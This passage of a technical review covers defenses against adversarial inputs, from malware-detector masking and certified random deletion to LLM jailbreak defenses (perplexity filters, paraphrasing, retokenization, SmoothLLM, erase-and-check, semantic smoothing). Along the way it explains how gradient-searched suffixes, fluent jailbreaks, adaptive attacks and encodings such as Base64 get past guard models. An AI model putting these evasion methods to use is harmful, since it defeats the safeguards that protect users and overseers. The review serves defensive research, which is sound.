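Masking can work without the defender knowing which instructions the attacker changed. Random gaps are likely to disrupt the particular combination of bytes the attack depends on, while leaving enough of the program for the detector to recognize ordinary malware. The best proportion to mask was 25%, because less masking stopped fewer attacks and more caused too many mistakes on unaltered programs.

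The researchers tested the defense on attacks that combined replacements with moved code. Without masking, these attacks succeeded in 83–100% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the program was malicious or harmless. With masking, they succeeded in 0–20%. Accuracy on unaltered programs fell slightly, to 94% for Endgame.

None of these attacks was designed to overcome masking. Lucas and colleagues warned that masking would probably be only a small obstacle to an attacker who adapted to it. Such an attacker could look for changes that work on average over many random masks, as Expectation over Transformation does for random changes to images. Masking also had no certificate of robustness, unlike the randomized deletion that other researchers proposed in 2023. Lucas and colleagues advised antivirus companies not to rely on machine learning alone and to add methods that directly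 analyze what a program does.

### A normalizer that learns from the detector

Each of these defenses depends on rules that a person wrote. *DRLDO* (Sewak, Sahay and Rathore, 2021) instead trains a normalizer by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The normalizer receives a list of 1,612 opcode counts from an existing detector. Opcodes are the parts of machine instructions that specify the operation. The normalizer reduces one count at a time to reverse the effect of junk instructions, then passes the edited list back to the detector. It never changes the file itself.

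The reward depends on p, the detector's estimated probability that the file is malicious. Each step earns p − 0.75 until p passes a high threshold, such as 0.99. Passing the threshold earns a large bonus and ends the attempt.

Sewak and colleagues used a separate program to add instructions to known malware, keeping only variants that the detector scored below 0.5. After normalization, the average score was about 0.6. The normalized instruction counts correlated at about 0.99 with those of the original malware, which the normalizer had never received. This correlation is the best evidence that the normalizer was undoing the changes and not just raising the score.

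The researchers' later survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection*, states that the detector now caught 60% of the variants it had previously missed. The original paper doesn't support that figure, because it reports an average score of 0.6, which isn't a detection rate. If the detector flags anything above 0.5, the average could be 0.6 whether it caught every variant or only slightly more than 20% of them. The reported scores also come from training rather than a separate set of files, so they don't show how well the normalizer handles new malware.

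The normalizer might also make harmless files look malicious. It was trained only on malicious files and received a higher reward whenever the detector rated a file as more likely to be malicious, but in use it would process every incoming file. Sewak and colleagues gave the detector's original false positive rate as 0.19%, but they did not report the rate after normalization.

Also, the program that disguised the malware in the test could only add instructions, and it was not designed to counter the normalizer. If an attacker replaced instructions instead, reducing counts could not restore the originals.

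## Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and retokenization for language models, 2023

The adversarial suffixes that appeared in July 2023 are easy to notice, unlike the changes that fool image classifiers, so defenders had some hope that simple preprocessing would work better on text than it had on images. That September, Jain and colleagues tested three defenses against the suffixes: perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and retokenization.

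### What the suffix search produced

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searches for a suffix to add to a request so that a model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The program starts with an arbitrary string and replaces one token at a time. At each step it uses the model's gradients to choose promising replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best.

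This search keeps a token only for its effect on the reply, regardless of readability, so neighboring tokens rarely belong together in a sentence. The researchers found some fragments that made sense, including a rough instruction to begin with the word they wanted, but other suffixes had less structure.

A suffix can also work on requests that weren't used to find it. For each of two open models, the researchers optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and on 84% with Meta's Llama 2.

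They then optimized suffixes on several open models at once and tried them on commercial models whose parameters they couldn't access. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and for 46.9% of those to GPT-4. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8% and 8.0%. The suffixes worked for 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues thought Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers might explain why the attack transferred so well to GPT-3.5.

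Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that they had no convincing way to stop such attacks.

### Measuring how improbable a prompt is

A perplexity filter takes advantage of the suffix being unreadable. For a text x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

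where p is the probability that a language model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. The quantity −log p measures how unexpected one token is. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats, and one with a probability of about 1 in 8,100 scores 9.

Suppose a request of 12 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each is followed by a suffix of 20 tokens at 9 nats each. The average is 6.75 nats, so the perplexity is e^6.75, or about 854. The request alone would have a perplexity of about 20.

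Ordinary text can hide a suffix by lowering the average. If the request had 200 ordinary tokens instead of 12, the whole prompt would score only about 35. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which divides the prompt into windows of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any window scores too high. A window inside the suffix scores e^9, or about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is.

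The researchers ran both filters on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, so these 2023 results are only weak evidence about today's much larger models. They computed perplexity with the same model that the filter was protecting. They set the threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests. The filters therefore passed every one of these requests that had no suffix, leaving the model to refuse them.

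With no defense, the suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, another open model. The windowed filter flagged essentially every prompt with a suffix. The plain filter did too, except on one model, where it missed about 1% of them.

### Harmless prompts with high scores

Jain and colleagues found that the filters also flagged harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model used to compute perplexity.

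If 100,000 harmless prompts and 10 attacks went through the windowed filter, it would catch all 10 attacks but also flag about 8,900 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 900 would be an attack. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting roughly one in ten ordinary prompts untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another defense, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. A more precise detector could also let a defender remove only the suffix. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes one that examines each token separately.

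A single typo can cause a false alarm in a perplexity filter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". One misspelled word has a large effect on the average in such a short sentence.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They used GPT-2 to score about 175,000 ordinary prompts and 1,407 attacks they had generated with Zou and colleagues' program. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some in which the program had left its starting string unchanged. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high-scoring ordinary prompts were mainly single words and short phrases, especially those containing misspellings,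 mathematics, program code, odd symbols or words in other languages.

A suffix prompt is never that short, because it contains a complete request as well as the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. They compared it with a plain threshold by the F₂ score,

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and R is recall, the share of attacks that the filter flags. The score gives more weight to recall, because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. The best plain threshold, close to 1,000, scored 87.2% on the test prompts. The classifier scored 94.2%.

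The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. Its reported scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts, far better than Jain and colleagues' filters achieved. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Alon and Kamfonas trained and tested the classifier on prompts from the same collections. They acknowledged that data closer to what people actually send would be better. They also didn't test an attacker who knew that the classifier tolerates high perplexity in short prompts.

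The test set also included 23 human-written jailbreaks. The classifier missed all of them because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

### Searching for a suffix with low perplexity

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can look for a suffix that is both effective and probable. To test this, Jain and colleagues changed the quantity that the search program minimizes to

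L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl,

where L_target is low when the model is likely to begin by agreeing, L_ppl is low when the text has low perplexity, and α sets the balance between the two.

With α at 0.1, almost all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger values of α, harmful requests succeeded less often with the suffixes than without them. The program had trouble making suffixes that were both probable and effective.

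Its results also depended on the length of the suffix, and the best of the three lengths tested was 10 tokens. These suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average without a filter, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues didn't report how many did both, but if the two outcomes were independent, it would be about one in six.

They concluded that the perplexity filter works even against an attacker with full knowledge of it. This seems too strong, because such an attacker can run the filter on each suffix and send only those that pass. A filter that stops most suffixes then mainly increases the number the attacker has to generate, which makes this kind of attack harder but still possible.

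Attackers who write fluent prompts from the start don't need this search. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 semantic attacks at any of the five thresholds tested.

Google DeepMind found a similar division in attacks on its commercial models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested defenses for two versions of Gemini 1.5 against prompt injections hidden in emails, rather than jailbreaks. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless inputs caught 75% of the unreadable injections on one version and 69% on the other, but none of the injections in natural language.

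### Rewriting the prompt with a second model

A paraphrase should keep the meaning of an ordinary request but change the exact tokens that make an adversarial suffix work. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited its output to 100 tokens. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
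|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing appeared to protect Vicuna much better than Alpaca, mostly because the models responded differently to plain harmful requests. Removing an adversarial suffix can only return a model to its usual behavior. Without a suffix, Vicuna refused nearly all the harmful requests and Guanaco complied with almost a third. On both models, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the success that the suffix had added. Alpaca complied with 95% of the plain requests, so it had almost no safeguards for a suffix to defeat or for paraphrasing to restore.

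Alpaca's rate even fell slightly below its rate for plain requests. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a harmful request instead of paraphrasing it, and Alpaca then received that refusal as its prompt. An attacker therefore has to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as the target's. On Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced the number of successful attacks from 74 to 5 and never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

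The defense also worsened answers to ordinary instructions, lowering performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5 answered some instructions instead of rewording them. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. The researchers expected a larger loss for prompts that teach the model a task through examples.

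For this reason, they recommended paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. If the windowed filter flagged 8.9% of ordinary prompts and paraphrasing made those answers 10% worse, answers to ordinary prompts would be less than 1% worse on average. This is a better use of a perplexity filter than rejecting flagged prompts, but it is still weak against fluent attacks.

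Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when Gemini 1.5 summarized emails that another model had paraphrased. They warned that complicated or detailed prompts might suffer more, and that their data might not include enough of those. Their results also show that paraphrasing can disrupt more than gibberish:

| Kind of injection | Success without defense | Success after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
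| Unreadable tokens | 84–99% | 0–1% |
| Natural language, first method | 98% | 0–1% |
| Natural language, second method | 82–88% | 36–40% |

The ranges cover both versions of Gemini. One of the two fluent attacks apparently depended on its exact wording, while the other often survived paraphrasing. The researchers hadn't optimized any of these injections against the paraphraser.

Jain and colleagues considered an attacker who adapts to the paraphraser. If the attacker knows the paraphraser's parameters, a search program can look for a prompt that makes it output a chosen adversarial string, which the target model then receives. They tried this with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, using the search program that Zou and colleagues had used for suffixes. It found a prompt that made Llama 2 reproduce all 10 tokens of the string.

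This experiment tested only whether the attacker could control the paraphrase, but that was the main obstacle to the attack. Diffusion purifiers for images have the same weakness. Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be harder when the paraphraser and its instructions are secret, and left that case to future work.

### Splitting the same text into different tokens

Retokenization leaves every letter of the prompt in place, so it can't reword an ordinary user's request as a paraphrase does.

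Many language models split text by byte pair encoding, or BPE. It starts with single characters and merges neighboring pieces according to a fixed list of priorities. Designers build this list by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair in a large body of text. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, use the word "unrelated" as an example. BPE first joins r and e, then a and t, then e and d. After five more merges, the whole word is one token.

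BPE-dropout ignores each possible merge with probability p at every step. It might split "unrelated" into "un", "relat" and "ed" one time, and into "u", "n", "relate" and "d" another. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting it to 1 leaves single characters.

Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout to train translation models on several splits of each word. They usually set p to 0.1 and returned to ordinary BPE after training. Jain and colleagues applied BPE-dropout to the prompts of models that were already trained. They expected a suffix to depend on a particular combination of tokens, which a different split might break up. For Vicuna and Guanaco, the best value of p was 0.4. The table again shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

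| Model | Suffix, ordinary tokens | Suffix, p = 0.4 | Plain request, ordinary tokens | Plain request, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenization was a much weaker defense than paraphrasing, since about half of the suffix attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still succeeded against it. It gave no protection on Falcon, which complied with most harmful requests anyway.

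Retokenization also weakened refusals. With it, Vicuna complied with 11% of the plain harmful requests, up from 6%, and Guanaco's rate rose slightly. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens but were worse at refusing them in unusual ones. This fits what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, except that here the defender supplied the unfamiliar form. Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout in training too, so that models would learn to refuse retokenized requests.

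Ordinary users would notice some loss of quality. On AlpacaEval, which scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Prompts also take up more tokens, which leaves less room for long conversations.

The loss may be smaller for newer models. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models trained to follow instructions on 20 benchmarks. They kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance when the text was randomly retokenized, and up to 90.8% when it was split into single characters. The models treated the unusual tokens much as if the text contained misspellings. These figures measure performance on ordinary tasks, not how reliably the models refuse. A model that understands a retokenized request may also be better at carrying out a harmful one.

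Jain and colleagues ran an adaptive test with suffixes designed to split into nearly the same tokens with or without BPE-dropout. At a dropout rate of p = 0.4, the suffixes succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, no more often than a plain request, and 50% of the time on Guanaco, about as often as the original suffixes. On Falcon, they did slightly better than the originals.

This test doesn't show that retokenization resists adaptive attacks, because the researchers searched for the suffixes with BPE-dropout turned off. A stronger attacker would use Expectation over Transformation to find a suffix that works across many random splits.

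### Why searching text is harder

Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about filters, writing that detectors of adversarial images had "universally failed" because an attacker could attack the detector and the classifier together. Jain and colleagues tried the same kind of adaptive attack on a language model and its perplexity filter, and the search program struggled. They argued that this difference between images and text should be taken seriously.

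Their explanation is that text is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap a token for another token. The gradient is only a guide to which swaps to try, so the program has to test thousands of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size in 2023, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Jain and colleagues allowed the attacker 513,000 evaluations of the models, the same number Zou and colleagues had used.

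A short suffix also leaves the program little freedom to combine two aims, such as low perplexity and a successful attack. Lengthening the suffix doesn't necessarily help, because each added token multiplies the number of possibilities, and the same amount of computation then covers a smaller fraction of them. With images, allowing larger changes doesn't increase the computation needed for the search, and every smaller change is still available.

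The computation required for the search also limits defenders, because adversarial training requires a steady supply of new attacks and a single suffix could take hours to generate even on several graphics processors. Jain and colleagues tried a version that required less computation, mixing human-written jailbreaks into the training data. Suffix attacks still succeeded 95–96% of the time. When they also trained the model directly against harmful answers, it repeated the same token over and over. Filters and preprocessing were therefore more attractive for text than they had been for images.

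Jain and colleagues also gave a practical reason not to require defenses to withstand an attacker with complete knowledge. Anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a suffix. They pointed out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also rely on secret parameters. This is a reasonable argument about which attackers matter, but keeping GPT-3.5's parameters secret had not stopped Zou and colleagues' suffixes from working on it. Jain and colleagues left open whether attacks designed to get past a filter or paraphraser would transfer as easily.

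The search also takes less computing time in absolute terms than the comparison with images suggests. Alon and Kamfonas generated their 1,407 prompts, which covered 67 harmful requests, in 50 hours on one graphics processor, or about 45 minutes per request. They didn't check how many of the prompts worked, so an effective attack may take longer, but that much time would not deter a determined attacker.

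The more basic problem is that Jain and colleagues tested the defenses against the search programs available in 2023. Those programs rarely found suffixes that were both fluent and effective, but this doesn't show that such suffixes are rare. Masked gradients had misled researchers about image defenses in the same way.

Jain and colleagues asked whether anyone could prove how much computation an attacker would need to break a given defense, since such a proof would hold whatever program the attacker used. They thought the most important question was whether much better search programs for text were possible. If so, language models would be in much the same position as image classifiers. Many later methods produced fluent jailbreaks, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a requirement that attacks must now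 meet in practice.

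## Random edits and erasure with mathematical guarantees, from 2023

Around the time Jain and colleagues asked for a proof that held against any search program, two other groups published defenses with proofs. These proofs assume limits on how an attacker may change a prompt, but not on how much computation the attacker may use.

A proof of this kind is called a certificate. A certificate for suffixes of up to 20 tokens covers every such suffix, including those that no search program has found, whereas a test in which a defense stops 500 out of 500 suffixes covers only those 500. The certificate holds only within its length limit and only if its assumptions are true, and an attacker can exceed the limit or violate the assumptions.

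### Changing random characters and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on randomized smoothing, an image classification method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. They had noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in one of Zou and colleagues' suffixes could reduce its success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM doesn't know where a suffix is, or whether there is one, so it makes changes anywhere in the prompt:

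1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak, and take the majority verdict.
5. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

The proof assumes that a suffix is k-unstable, which means that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Let α be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the whole defense works is then

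Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and α = 0.8, the defense works with a probability of about 0.988. With α = 0.05, the probability is about 6 in a million. Voting makes a good defense better and a bad one worse, and the dividing line is at one half.

The value of α depends on how many of the random changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes M of them, then

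α ≈ Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k up to the smaller of M and m_S.

This ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If k is 8, changing 10% of the characters gives an α of about 0.8. Changing 5% alters only eight characters, all of which would have to be in the suffix, so α is less than 0.01.

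With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. With two copies, it reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes fluent prompts and revises them until the target complies. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The defense multiplies the number of answers the model generates by N, and altering the input makes the model less accurate on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When there were few copies, heavier changes could raise the measured success of attacks, because the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and the judge counted this reply as a jailbreak.

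Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they attacked a similar defense with one and used the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These did no better than ordinary suffixes. Missing gradients had misled the designers of image defenses, so this result is weak evidence that a better attack doesn't exist.

### How fragile suffixes are

Certificates for images cover attacker changes up to a set size, whereas k in SmoothLLM's certificate is a property of the suffix, which the attacker chooses. If an attacker finds a suffix that survives most random edits, k is large, α is small, and the formula correctly predicts that the defense will fail.

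Real suffixes aren't strictly k-unstable anyway. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that an attack's success falls off exponentially as more characters change, without dropping abruptly to zero. They therefore allow a small share ε of altered copies to succeed even after k changes. For suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

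Six changes bring this down to about 4.4%, which meets a 5% target. They then calculated that ten copies are typically enough for 95% protection.

This describes the suffixes more accurately but gives up much of a certificate's purpose. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted the curve to existing attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt, so their result is a forecast for similar suffixes and doesn't cover unknown ones.

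### Deleting the end of the prompt

Erase-and-check, the defense in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), needs no assumption about fragility. It runs a safety filter on the prompt, deletes the last token, runs the filter again, and continues until it has deleted d tokens. If the filter flags any version, erase-and-check rejects the prompt. Suppose someone asks the publisher's chatbot "Who did it?" and adds a suffix of six tokens. After six deletions, the filter checks only "Who did it?"

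To prove the guarantee, suppose an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request P that the filter recognizes as harmful. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it and erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

The filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the defense's accuracy against every suffix within the limit, and measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues used two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, recognized all 120 harmful requests in its test set.

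A single flag is enough because the certificate only has to cover harmful prompts made to look safe. An attacker has no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add text. Checking for a suffix of up to d tokens takes d + 1 calls. Checking for one block inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens takes about nd calls, and if the attacker can scatter separate tokens through the prompt, the number grows roughly as nᵈ. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, although the safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens.

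Each additional check can also raise a false alarm. "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" is an ordinary programming question, but deleting its last three words leaves "How do I kill a child", which a filter should flag. In Kumar and colleagues' tests for suffixes, erase-and-check still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. These prompts were short questions written by ChatGPT on subjects such as supply and demand or Marie Curie. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested erase-and-check on AlpacaEval's more varied instructions, but there it reduced Llama 2's win rate from 90.4% to 56.4%. They attributed such losses to false alarms.

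Kumar and colleagues also proposed faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts and have no certificate. One caught over 90% of suffix attacks while checking 30% of the shortened prompts.

### Random deletion for malware

Lucas and colleagues had masked random instruction bytes to protect malware classifiers, but had no proof that this would work against new attacks. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) gave a proof for a similar method in *RS-Del*. RS-Del deletes each byte of a file with probability p, classifies what remains with a model such as MalConv, and takes the majority verdict over many random deletions. Huang and colleagues train the classifier on files with bytes deleted this way, so it learns to classify a file from very little of it.

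The certificate covers edit distance, the number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another. It may seem odd that deletion alone protects against all three. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining fragment could just as well have come from the original file. If the classifier labels a share μ of the original's fragments malicious, the attacker can't push that share below μ − 1 + pʳ. The verdict is safe as long as this is at least one half, which gives a certified radius of

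r\* = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log p ⌋.

Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius holds for any mixture of the three edits. They have to estimate μ from a sample of fragments, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
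| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

When 99.5% of bytes are deleted, even a perfect classifier can't get a certified radius above 138 bytes, so the median file's radius is close to the maximum. For 91% of files, the classifier was right and the certificate covered at least 128 edits. Results were worse on a second collection of files, where deleting 99% of bytes reduced accuracy to 86.9%.

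A radius of 128 bytes would be useful against simple evasion. Huang and colleagues tested signature rules of the kind malware analysts use and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But 137 bytes is typically about 0.06% of a file, and Demetrio and colleagues' attacks had changed about 2%. When Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks on RS-Del without limiting the number of edits, four went well beyond the distance it could certify. In these tests, though without any proof, RS-Del still withstood four of the six attacks better than the undefended classifier did, and Lucas and colleagues' attack, which moves code around, succeeded 20 percentage points less often.

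### Hiding parts of a prompt

RS-Del's guarantee suits prompts less well than programs, because the attacker's edits must be missing from at least half of the copies, which requires deleting much of the input. MalConv can often classify a program from 0.5% of its bytes, but 0.5% of a 200-word prompt is one word.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, nevertheless reported a substantial certificate. Their method hides random tokens of the prompt and takes a vote, using a version of Llama 3 that they had trained to recognize harmful requests from partial text. If an attacker changes r of T tokens and the model sees s of them, the chance that it sees none of the changed ones is

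ρ = C(T − r, s) / C(T, s).

They reported a median certified radius of 8 tokens when the model sees 70% of the prompt, with almost no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The paper's proof supports a much smaller radius than that. A single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, which is enough to swing the vote. The steps of the proof require the winning verdict to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), which is impossible unless ρ is above one half, but the published theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. Under the stricter condition, a model that sees 70% of the tokens isn't certified against even one change. A model that sees 10% could be certified against six at most, compared with the reported median of 28, and its accuracy on MMLU was only 34.2%. The method may still stop many attacks in practice.

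### What attackers are free to change

| Defense | What the proof assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | The jailbreak fails once k characters of the suffix have changed | Sturdier suffixes, and prompts without a suffix |
| Erase-and-check | The attacker adds at most d tokens to a request that the filter recognizes | Longer additions, and reworded requests |
| RS-Del | The attacker makes at most r single-byte edits | Larger changes to the file |

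Limiting the size of a change makes sense for images because people notice larger changes. Kumar and colleagues point out that someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to hide anything. A malware author has to keep the program working, but can still add thousands of bytes to it, and packing replaces nearly the whole file. These limits therefore reflect what researchers were able to prove, and attackers have little reason to stay within them.

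Erase-and-check comes closest to blocking a whole class of attacks. Zou and colleagues' suffixes were 20 tokens long, and a defender who expects longer ones can raise d, which adds one filter call per extra token. The obstacle is that false alarms become more frequent as d grows. Neither erase-and-check's certificate nor SmoothLLM's applies to a semantic jailbreak, because, as *Breaking the Assumptions* notes, a fluent prompt may contain no string whose removal would stop the attack.

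### Rewriting without a proof

Ji and colleagues, who included all four members of the SmoothLLM team, kept the vote but replaced the random characters with rewrites that preserve meaning. Their method, semantic smoothing, has the model itself alter each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways. The model can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, or translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat the prompt.

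A small neural network learns which rewrite suits each prompt. Its reward increases when the model refuses an attack or answers an ordinary question correctly. For attacks, the network learned to select summaries and reformatting more often, which change the prompt a lot. A summary can remove a fictional story meant to mislead the model. For ordinary instructions, the network more often selected spelling and tense corrections, which change little.

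Paraphrasing loses the certificate that random edits provide. SmoothLLM's formula works because the chance that random edits land in a suffix can be calculated. No such calculation exists for a paraphrase, because its wording depends on the whole prompt, including the attacker's text. Ji and colleagues offered no proof and relied on tests. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests, using prompts made for the undefended model. AutoDAN is an attack that automatically refines human-written jailbreaks.

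| Defense | Suffixes | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, characters replaced | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 62.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

Semantic smoothing had by far the smallest effect on ordinary answers. Part of its advantage may come from training its network on other examples of the suffix and PAIR attacks. When the attacks targeted the defended model directly, PAIR succeeded against semantic smoothing 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%. Erase-and-check did slightly better against adaptive PAIR, which succeeded 28% of the time, but worse against AutoDAN, which succeeded 60% of the time.

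When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with unreadable suffixes, it turned 83 of the suffixes into recognizable instructions, most often to answer in a particular format or as program code. People who saw two such paraphrases and one of the model's original answers picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes may therefore work partly through a meaning that affects the model but is unreadable to people. Paraphrasing such a suffix may turn it into a fluent jailbreak instead of removing it.

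Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined the two approaches. They change characters or words at random, repair each copy with one of Ji and colleagues' seven rewrites, and take a vote. Their theorem guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ),

where α is now the chance that the model refuses a single repaired copy. For 95% protection with ten copies, α has to be about 0.89. SmoothLLM's binomial formula gives the same protection with an α of only about 0.7, so the new theorem is the weaker of the two. Neither can tell a defender which prompts meet the condition.

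Lin and colleagues' tests show that many fluent prompts don't meet this condition. Their best version of the defense stopped every suffix attack on Vicuna and barely affected how well the model followed ordinary instructions. But AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded on 38% of requests to Vicuna, down from 80% without the defense, and on 31% of requests to GPT-3.5, down from 64%.

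## Decoding disguised prompts before they are judged, 2023 to 2026

An encoding can change every character of a prompt, so a certificate that covers a limited number of edits does not protect against it. But a defender may be able to recover the original text, which makes encoded prompts the jailbreaks most similar to packed malware. The attack works only if the target model can decode the prompt, so a decoder must exist, and a defender can try to run one before judging the prompt.

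### Why a guard misses what the model understands

Wei and colleagues' explanation, that safety training covers fewer forms of text than general training does, also applies to guard models, the separate classifiers that judge prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. It blocked 81.6% of plain harmful requests but 32.7% of the same requests translated into Zulu. It blocked 4.8% in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, and 2.6% in Base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

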